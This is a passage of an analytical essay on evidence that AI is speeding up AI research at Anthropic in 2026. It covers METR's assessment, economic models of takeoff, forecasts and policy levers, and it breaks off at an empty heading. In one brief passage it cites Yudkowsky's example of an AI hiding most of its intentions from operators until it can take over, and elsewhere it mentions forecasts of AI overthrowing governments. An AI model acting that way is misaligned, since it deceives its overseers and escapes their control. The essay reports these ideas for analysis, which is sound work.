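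Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that settling the dispute will take experiments. A company could give its teams random amounts of staff and compute and see which make more progress, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper alternative: asking research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

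## Assessments made inside AI companies in 2026

Research managers can answer such questions because they know how much compute their experiments use, how good their unreleased models are, and how researchers spend their time. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that outsiders have relied mainly on what the companies chose to tell them.

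The companies' public summaries can leave out a lot. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic had become less confident of this because models were scoring so high on its most concrete tests that the tests could no longer measure further improvement. METR, the organisation that analysed the NanoGPT speedrun, read a private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differ. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more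 than "less than two".

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In November METR published a much fuller investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The investigators interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

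METR found that scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been understated, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

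Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and no change in the rate before or after it. When unreleased internal models are included, the scores look more like a steadily faster climb, and the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9. A single jump would be consistent with one unusually good idea or one unusually large model, whereas a steeper slope suggests that the research process itself has sped up. These results apply to well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how far the scores reflect ability at messier work. Anthropic's models are also close to the top of many of the tests.

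METR guessed that AI itself caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace of progress has doubled, that means AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, or 40 percent of total progress. METR thought other factors had probably played a part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which fits Kaplan's later disclosure about the size of Anthropic's training runs. METR also found that AI working alone was not yet producing major advances at the core of model training, although some researchers had seen early hints of this.

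Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it aimed to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still say that it had seen key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but it could not describe them. These records would be very useful for judging whether reinvestment or insight better explains the pace of progress, because an account of the bottlenecks might show whether researchers were waiting for chips or for ideas. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI are also missing. Publishing the hidden evidence might not have settled the question, since METR found that much of it had several plausible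 interpretations.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. The 1.9 figure is reasonably good evidence that something changed at Anthropic in late 2025, but the 80 percent figure is an informed guess by a few people who saw evidence that nobody else can check.

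### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress by helping researchers, it must have made them much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, explains why. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra speed. Suppose again that compute contributes 47 percent of the growth on a logarithmic scale and software 53 percent. To double the total, the growth rate of software has to rise by a factor of

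(2 − 0.47) / 0.53 ≈ 2.9

Cotra's own estimate of the gain in software progress is 2.5 to 3 times. Labour is only one input to better algorithms. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and experimental compute grows no faster than before, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in software progress. Cotra widens her software range to 2 to 3 times, which implies a gain in labour of 4 to 9 times. She then adjusts for faster progress using up the easy ideas sooner, and arrives at about 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain from internal models at about 12 times.

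Cotra compares a tenfold gain in this sense to each researcher having ten days for every day that passes outside. This is different from having ten times as many staff. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

### Direct measures of AI's help

More direct measurements mostly suggest a smaller gain, though each measures something different. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked technical workers how AI tools had changed the value of their work. The median answers for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, while the median for speed was 3 times. METR's staff gave the lowest answers for value, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

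Internal company surveys have further problems. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and found that it provided little evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". Even a careful question can be hard to interpret. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt asked what a fourfold gain would mean. His straightforward reading was that Anthropic would be equally happy if it had no AI but its employees did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. He considered a gain of that size very unlikely at the time.

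Counts of code are easier to collect but harder to convert into a measure of research productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that the increase still implies researchers had become more than twice as productive. The argument assumes that code is as good and concise as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

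A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight working hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This was only a pilot on one task with an obvious measure of success. It also compared two AI models, so it shows how quickly the tools are improving but not how much faster people work with AI than without it.

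Anthropic has proposed a different measure, the share of research that AI leads. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating, and because they belong to the same family as the models they rated, a shared blind spot could distort the result. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

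Even if the 26 percent figure is correct, it does not measure a speedup. If AI took over 26 percent of what researchers used to spend their time on, and they did the rest at their old speed, they would do 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as much work. For a tenfold gain, the work that people still led would have to go more than seven times as fast. That is possible, since AI can write code and run experiments for projects that people direct, but the 26 percent figure is not evidence of it.

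### Tadepalli's reply

The cause of the acceleration matters for Anthropic's safety policy as well as for economic theory. According to Cotra, one of the policy's thresholds requires that progress be twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, be a plausible cause of the speedup. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early-warning threshold.

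METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experimental compute. Tadepalli based his reply of November 28 on this distinction. He starts from Greenblatt's formula, which raises research labour to the power 0.55 and experimental compute to the power 0.45. If AI makes researchers four times as productive and experimental compute stays the same, software progress becomes 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast.

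Researchers now have many more ideas ready to test, so an additional chip is also worth about 2.1 times as much as before. A company that had been buying the right amount of compute should therefore buy more. If the price stays the same, it should stop only when experimental compute has quadrupled too. Software progress then runs at

4^0.55 × 4^0.45 = 4 times the old pace

On a logarithmic scale, AI's effect on labour and the extra compute contribute 55 and 45 percent of their combined effect, however large the gain in productivity. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80 percent, which attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to experimental compute and leaves 20 percent unexplained.

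If Tadepalli is right, researchers may have sped up much less than Cotra inferred. With his weights, a 2.9-fold rise in the pace of software progress requires a sevenfold gain in labour if experimental compute stays on its old path, but only a 2.9-fold gain if compute rises by the same factor. The lower figure is much easier to reconcile with the surveys and the pilot experiment.

Some of METR's interviews support him. One researcher said that people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. Another credited "claudification" with letting people run many more experiments at once. A third was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". If that is typical, AI has removed the shortage of programming time, and researchers are now limited by compute, which money buys directly, and ideas, which it may not buy. METR expected no significant shortage of experimental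 compute over the following year. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can simply get more compute.

### What if extra compute costs more?

The 44 percent figure assumes that each additional unit of compute costs the same as the last, which Tadepalli thinks is probably false. Anthropic can rent more chips or divert existing ones from training and customers, and both are likely to become more expensive the more it needs. The table gives his model's results for several rates of price increase, assuming researchers are four times as productive.

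| Rise in the price of additional compute each time experimental compute doubles | Resulting growth in experimental compute | AI's share of what AI and compute add together | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 times | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 2.8 times | 63% | 50% |
| 50% | 2.0 times | 72% | 57% |
| 100% | 1.6 times | 78% | 62% |
| 150% | 1.5 times | 81% | 64% |

So the claim that AI caused less than half of the acceleration holds only if the price rises by less than about 15 percent per doubling. The premium Anthropic paid for short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026 makes such a small rise hard to believe.

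Tadepalli answers that AI's share would reach METR's 80 percent only if the price rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling, which he finds too steep. That 80 percent matches the third column of the table. Calculated the same way as his 44 percent, the share would be 64 percent, so higher prices alone can't make his model match METR's figure. He also argues that if labour and compute are complements, as the interviews suggest, AI's share stays below 75 percent even if the price quadruples with each doubling.

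Anthropic's spending on compute provides a rough check on whether the extra compute arrived. That spending tripled between 2024 and 2025, then grew 4.7-fold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. If experimental compute grew in line with the total, it ended up about 1.5 times as large as it would have been at the earlier growth rate. By Greenblatt's formula, that would speed up software progress by about 20 percent, a small part of the nearly threefold rise in Cotra's argument. Labour, including new hires, would then account for about four-fifths of the joint effect.

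This check is far from conclusive. You's figures cover Anthropic's total spending on compute, and research may have taken a growing share of it. Anthropic might also have slowed its spending growth if its researchers had not become more productive, in which case the old trend is the wrong comparison. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing its quarterly spending on experiments.

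Tadepalli anticipated the objection that Anthropic may have been slow to adjust. He calculated that AI deserves 80 percent of the credit only if the company had made less than a third of the ideal increase in experimental compute after a year. He would be "shocked" if frontier laboratories were not thinking every month about how to allocate compute. But a company can decide quickly and still be short of capacity, as Anthropic was.

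METR's figure could also hold if the weight on labour were 0.9 instead of the 0.55 the formula assumes. Tadepalli considers this implausible because companies spend more on research compute than on staff. If they spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, the weight on labour should be below 0.55.

Part of the disagreement may be about how to credit the additional compute. On Tadepalli's charitable reading, METR credited AI with the benefits of that compute because it became worth buying only once AI had arrived. METR's 80 percent would then be the share of the acceleration that would not have happened without AI, and Tadepalli's 44 percent would be the share that came through AI's effect on labour. Both figures could be correct for the same year. If the question is only about the inputs, AI's share was probably above 44 percent because the price of compute rose, but the evidence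 is too thin to say by how much.

### OpenAI and Google

There is much less evidence about other companies. The hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding models means that the company was using AI labour on a rapidly growing scale, but it does not measure how much the research benefited. Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI generated half of the new code at Google, a figure with the same weakness as Anthropic's count of code. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI, according to Bot Mutiny, but they were testing how well the company monitored its AI agents. It is therefore unknown whether research at OpenAI or Google has sped up as much as at Anthropic.

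Revenue is visible from outside, but it is a poor substitute for internal assessments. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share grows, even if neither company speeds up.

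### When money buys research labour

The conceptual insight account depends on a limit to how much money can speed up progress, and AI labour weakens this limit. In Greenblatt's formula, a company that doubles its experimental compute but can't find more good researchers speeds up software progress by 37 percent. If it can also double its research labour by running more copies of a model, progress is twice as fast. The real gain would be smaller, because copies of the same model may pursue the same ideas. Still, the same chips can run either experiments or AI researchers, so one budget can pay for both research ideas and the experiments that test them.

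Yudkowsky's "cognitive reinvestment", in which a system improves its own thinking, did not need customers. Cognitive and commercial reinvestment came together at Anthropic in 2026, where customers' payments for Claude helped rent the chips on which Claude worked on its successors. Money partly bought the insight that comes out of this process, so dividing the credit between the commercial and conceptual accounts is to that extent artificial.

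Companies with equal budgets would not necessarily find the same ideas, however. If a model that anyone can rent can find an idea, another funded group could probably have found it too. But the most capable models are often unreleased, and Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. How much a company gains from using AI as a researcher therefore depends on the model it already has, which is a product of earlier ideas as well as earlier spending.

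The reinvestment and insight accounts also remain distinct for the largest ideas. The clearest gains in METR's interviews were in writing code and running more experiments, and one researcher still named ideas as a bottleneck. AI agents that test thousands of small changes reduce the cost of small discoveries, which were already the less expensive kind. An agent that came up with something as important as the transformer would be much stronger evidence that money can buy deep insight, but METR's published findings don't describe such an agent.

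## What each explanation implies for the speed of takeoff

Once AI systems do much of the research on their successors, the speed of takeoff depends on whether progress is limited by ideas or by money and what it buys, such as chips and electricity. These two limits lead to different forecasts of how long takeoff will last and how much warning people will get.

### A long boom or a sudden jump

If commercial reinvestment sets the pace, AI cannot improve much faster than companies can sell it, raise capital, and obtain chips and power. Capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year. If it tripled every year, it would reach $27 trillion in three years, more than a fifth of current world output. Investors could not sustain that growth unless AI had already made the economy much larger. Takeoff should therefore last for years and show up in economic statistics before AI far surpasses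 people.

If the conceptual insight account is right, takeoff could come suddenly and on existing chips, because a new idea requires neither new factories nor a prior rise in sales. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so a method that made AI 100 times as efficient would match nearly four years of chip growth, and a company might adopt it within months. Past investment would make the jump bigger, because whoever found the method could use it at once on all the chips that companies had already bought.

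### Christiano's forecast about world output

The best-known statement of the gradual view is Christiano's 2018 forecast that world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic growth in history. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, while at the present rate of about 3 percent, doubling takes more than 23 years.

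Yudkowsky expected economic output to stay near its trend until an AI was powerful enough to take over, after which people would no longer be measuring it. One reason was regulation. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining delay is bureaucratic, so an AI that designs one in an hour would save almost no time. Another was that a small technical improvement can have a sudden effect. For example, an AI that can hide 95 percent of its intentions from its operators has reason to wait until it can hide all of them before acting.

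The record to late 2026 supports parts of both views. Christiano was right that investors would spend enormous sums and that AI would earn a lot of money before it far surpassed people. In 2023 he suggested using revenue as a test. Suppose that believers in fast takeoff think AI's yearly revenue before takeoff could reach anything from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely. If revenue passes $100 billion, four of the six steps have passed without one, so the odds in favor of gradual takeoff should triple. The combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI reached about $100 billion in July 2026.

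Steven Byrnes objected that a belief in fast takeoff does not predict revenue, just as the conservation of energy does not predict how quickly tritium decays. It had also been obvious for decades that software could earn billions from work such as translation. Christiano answered that anyone who expects the earlier effects of AI to be small must think some level of revenue is too high, and should say which. Byrnes is right that the threefold figure depends on a distribution that few of Christiano's opponents had endorsed. But revenue of $100 billion is harder to reconcile with the view that AI will matter little until the very end.

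The wider economy has so far behaved more as Yudkowsky expected, but this is weak evidence for his view because Christiano's forecast also allows for ordinary growth at this stage. Revenue of $100 billion is less than a tenth of one percent of world output. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three years.

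The timing of takeoff could soon provide stronger evidence. For world output to grow 19 percent in a year, it would have to rise by about $23 trillion. If AI revenue quadrupled every year from $100 billion, its yearly increase would not reach $23 trillion before the second half of 2030. (Revenue is only a rough guide to added output, since customers may gain more than they pay.) If AI far surpasses people sooner than that, Christiano's forecast will probably fail, even though he was largely right about investment. He now considers such an early arrival quite possible. In an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year, unless companies slow down.

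### A research loop and a money loop

Christiano's argument is mostly about money and Yudkowsky's is mostly about what AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues include both in one model. They describe each link in the model with an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. In the core loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements to the algorithms.

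The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities. Suppose that 1 percent more algorithmic efficiency makes AI 0.8 percent more capable, and that 1 percent more capability yields 0.5 percent more improvements. The loop's strength is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If any elasticity is zero, the loop's strength is zero. For example, an AI that writes perfect code would not speed up research if progress depended entirely on knowing which experiments to run.

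Efficiency also affects research directly, because the easy improvements run out. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster with no more people or chips, is

direct effect of efficiency on new improvements + strength of the core loop > 1

If the direct effect is 0.5, the total in the example is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, and progress gradually slows. If capability's effect on new improvements rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the total becomes 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.06, and each gain makes the next one come sooner.

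The money loop, from output to investment, is the commercial reinvestment cycle, either for one company or for the whole economy. The money can buy training compute and data, which improve the next AI directly, or experimental compute and AI researchers, which improve the algorithms. After an adjustment for ideas getting harder to find, the condition becomes

core loop + loop through training compute and data + loop through research compute > 1

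With the original numbers, the adjusted core loop is 0.4/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Suppose that 1 percent more capability raises revenue by 0.2 percent, that compute affects capability as strongly as efficiency does, and that 1 percent more research compute yields 0.5 percent more improvements. Ignoring data, the other two loops then add 0.16 each, for a total of 1.12. No single loop is strong enough to produce an acceleration, but the three together are. Reinvestment could therefore push AI research over the threshold even if customers' money alone would not.

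The formula assumes that investment rises in step with output and that extra chips do not cost much more. Neither assumption is safe, given the premium Anthropic paid for short-term computing contracts in 2026. The money loop also takes longer because it requires building data centres, which is partly why Cunningham and colleagues left it out of their main calculation.

AI might get rapidly better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, but not at the messier work that most customers would pay for. Progress would then speed up inside AI companies while economic output stayed on its old trend, as Yudkowsky expected, even if customers' money had paid for all the research.

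An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose that two parts of training each use half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts the compute needed for that part by 90%, the total falls to 55% of its original level, so efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Even if that part no longer needed any compute, efficiency would only double. To an outside observer, the early part of such a spurt would look much like the start of takeoff.

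### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of how close the core loop is to sustaining itself, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assumed that the returns to research are 1, and found that multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 ECI points. If better algorithms help as much as extra compute does, the condition is

1 × 6.5 × (proportional rise in research effort per ECI point) > 1

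so each point has to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic would therefore meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' actual productivity gain is about 9 percent per point. They measure from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in the spring of 2026 Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. Spreading that gain over the 16 points gives ln(4)/16, or about 9 percent per point.

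The fourfold gain is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and it measures people's work, which is only part of research effort. With labour weighted at 0.55, as in Greenblatt's formula, the estimate drops from 9 percent to about 5 percent. But the 9 percent is an average over more than a year in which the gain from each point was rising, so the gain from the latest points was probably higher.

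The threshold depends on an uncertain estimate of the returns to research. If the returns are 0.6, each ECI point has to raise research productivity by 26 percent, and if they are 1.7, by 9 percent. Published data are consistent with both values. The calculation is therefore useful mainly for identifying the quantity to watch, and it does not show how far away the threshold is.

Seven weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. Cotra inferred a tenfold gain in labour from this. Using that figure instead of the fourfold one raises the gain per point to ln(10)/16, or 14 percent, just short of the threshold. This estimate is generous, because Anthropic's models had probably gained more than 16 points by October and the calculation again treats people's work as the whole of research effort. Still, METR's finding is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues'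 statement that the return was increasing.

### Extrapolating from Anthropic

Cotra then considered what would happen if the acceleration compounded, with more capable AI further speeding up researchers, who would then produce more capable AI sooner. She concluded that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The speed of takeoff depends heavily on whether progress compounds. Suppose Anthropic now makes in one year the progress that used to take two. If its pace doubles with every such block of progress, the next block takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on, so an unlimited number of blocks would fit into two years. If the pace instead stays at twice the old rate, every block takes a year.

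Cotra's own argument gives a reason for caution, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The help from AI therefore has to keep growing just to hold the pace at double, and progress would accelerate further only if that help grew even faster. METR found nothing that would clearly prevent such acceleration, and Mowshowitz summarises the assessment as having observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns. But most of the evidence is secret, and bottlenecks often become visible only when they start to slow progress.

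In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) tried several extrapolations for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They interpreted METR's figures as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. The table gives their dates for a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

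| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the exponential growth in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the rise in the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in the research gain from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
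| Run the group's full model, keeping only the cases that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement among these dates is less impressive than it looks, because the methods share much of their evidence, nearly all of it from one company over about a year. Before METR's report, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration this large by November 2026. With such a poor fit, either the model or the observation may be wrong. METR itself would not have been surprised by a total speedup of only 1.3.

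A recent speedup also needed no feedback from AI research. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested different curves by how well each predicted later data, and found that three of four measures of capability had accelerated because of reasoning models. This looks like what the insight account predicts, since progress became faster when a new method arrived. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the doubling at Anthropic came on top of most of that speedup, and the original shift to reasoning models cannot explain it.

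Another idea of that kind, or a single large increase in compute, could have caused some of the newer acceleration. Todd noted in the spring that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. A jump in size brings forward capabilities that would have come later anyway, and a company cannot repeat it every few months. METR's later evidence on training compute makes such a jump a less likely explanation for the whole year's acceleration.

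People who know all of this still disagree about the speed of takeoff. Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that three months of evidence changed his mind and that he now expects superintelligence by 2030. Two weeks later he published *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, who led the study of chess software. Kokotajlo gave a more than 50 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that surpasses every human expert before 2029. Erdil gave it about a 20 percent chance, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

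### If compute grows more slowly

Forecasts change greatly if research depends on chips rather than on researchers. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

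They assumed that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute alone. When experimental compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency settles into growing at a fixed multiple of its rate. Since both the time horizon and total research compute had grown at steady rates, it follows that

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

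If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the time horizon. The assumptions imply that within a family of models built by the same methods, the horizon should rise with training compute in a straight line on logarithmic axes. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope for both families accounted for about 91 percent of the variation within them, or 95 percent after a correction for the amount of training text. Two families are a small sample, and the line seemed to flatten for the largest models.

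They then used OpenAI's projections from 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, an AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. For instance, five doublings at seven months each take about three years. If the growth rate halves after two years, five doublings take about 11 months longer and ten take almost four years longer.

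If returns to compute are diminishing, as the flattening suggests, the delays grow, and the wait for week-long tasks increases by seven years instead of two. Whether human staff also contribute to research matters less. With plausible weights on staff, halving the growth of compute lowers horizon growth by 45 percent instead of 50.

The commercial account would predict these delays if chips set the limit on progress. But the assumptions also exclude a software intelligence explosion, as Whitfill and colleagues say. Labour has no effect on research in their main model, so even a million AI researchers could make no more progress than the available experiments already allow. METR's finding casts doubt on that assumption for Anthropic in 2026, although the assumption fits the company better if Tadepalli is right that much of the speedup came from extra experimental compute. The forecast is best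 read as an estimate for the case where AI researchers cannot make up for missing chips.

### Efficiency and capability

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) assumes the opposite, that the number of chips is fixed, and asks whether AI labour could still sustain an explosion. The usual models treat research labour as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

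His model therefore separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from efficiency (how much research a given number of chips can do on those tasks). An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace of research. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks, and the population of AI researchers does not grow.

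Each condition is a ratio that has to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research inputs = 0.92/0.86 ≈ 1.07

capability returns = shrinkage of the human-only share / [(1 − σ) × growth of research inputs] ≈ 3.45

The growth rates are yearly changes in natural logarithms, and Tadepalli sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, at 0.61. He could not observe the human-only share, so he inferred it from METR's time horizons and the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests. On his estimates, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that AI could not yet do. If people still had to do half of the research, one doubling would reduce their share to 20 percent and a second to 8 percent. He then counted only the 46 percent of horizon growth that he attributes to software, since chips are fixed in an explosion of this kind.

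Both ratios are above 1, but efficiency only just. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

He warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose. The more robust result is that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since it had the lower ratio in 80 percent of the simulations. Better knowledge of efficiency growth alone would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

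The measure of research inputs in these simulations deserves more doubt than it gets. Tadepalli measures inputs by the growth of laboratories' staff, about 2.4-fold a year. If experimental compute also counts, and total inputs have grown fourfold a year, the efficiency returns fall to about 0.66 and no explosion occurs at his central estimates. He states that his model leaves out shortages of experimental and training compute, so it cannot show whether such shortages would stop an explosion that AI labour could otherwise sustain.

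### Bought ideas can be fast and rare insights slow

Takeoff could be fast even if the commercial account is right, so the choice between the commercial and insight accounts does not determine the forecast. In Tadepalli's result, the likely bottleneck is efficiency, which rises largely through the sort of improvement that funded teams find by trial and error. If AI agents can find such improvements for the price of the computing, then ideas can be bought, as the commercial account says, and takeoff could still be very fast without new chips.

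If progress depends on rare insights, takeoff could just as easily be slow. If current AI lacks something important, as Sutskever suspects, companies might automate all routine research and then wait years for the missing idea. Yudkowsky's sudden jump requires an insight that is within reach and powerful enough to change what existing chips can do.

| | Each gain in AI strongly speeds up research | Each gain in AI speeds up research only a little |
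|---|---|---|
| Money can buy most ideas | AI researchers make many small improvements very quickly, and takeoff is fast even without a breakthrough | Progress follows budgets and chip supply, and takeoff lasts for years |
| The important ideas are rare | Little may happen for a long time, and then one insight starts a sudden takeoff | Progress comes in occasional jumps with long gaps between them |

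The speed of takeoff depends more on the strength of the research loop than on who pays for ideas. Money matters most when the loop is slightly too weak to sustain itself, because revenue can make up the shortfall. In that case, takeoff would go no faster than companies could build data centres, and its effects would be visible in the economy. If the loop can sustain itself, the first signs will be in research records and unreleased models, and revenue may look ordinary until late in the takeoff.

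## What each explanation implies for slowing or steering AI

Slowing AI, or changing what it becomes good at, requires acting on something a government or company can control. Each policy limits a different step in turning money into capability, and which limits would work depends on which explanation is right.

| What the policy limits | If commercial reinvestment sets the pace | If conceptual insight sets the pace |
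|---|---|---|
| Revenue and capital | Progress slows once companies can buy fewer chips | Little changes until nobody can afford to test a good idea |
| Chips and data centres | Progress slows with the supply | A better method can make up for missing chips |
| Single training runs | Capability levels off near the limit | Better methods keep raising capability below the limit |
| Experimental compute | Fewer trials produce fewer improvements | The important ideas may come from cheap experiments |
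| The spread of ideas | Rivals find the same method within months | Rivals may need years |

### Revenue and capital

If money sets the pace, a tax on AI revenue should slow progress. The earlier rough estimate from Anthropic's accounts was that each dollar the company spent in 2025 brought back $1.05 to $1.30 in the first nine months of 2026. A 10 percent tax on revenue would have cut that to between $0.78 and $1.05, which is about where the cycle stops sustaining itself.

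However, a tax would take effect slowly, because Anthropic held $131 billion at the end of June, enough to cover nearly three years of operating costs at its 2026 rate. The tax would therefore work mainly by making investors expect smaller profits. It would have little effect on a laboratory like DeepSeek, which had few customers when it nearly caught up with the leader. None of this can be tested against the published accounts, because the companies' funding has only grown.

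### Chips and data centres

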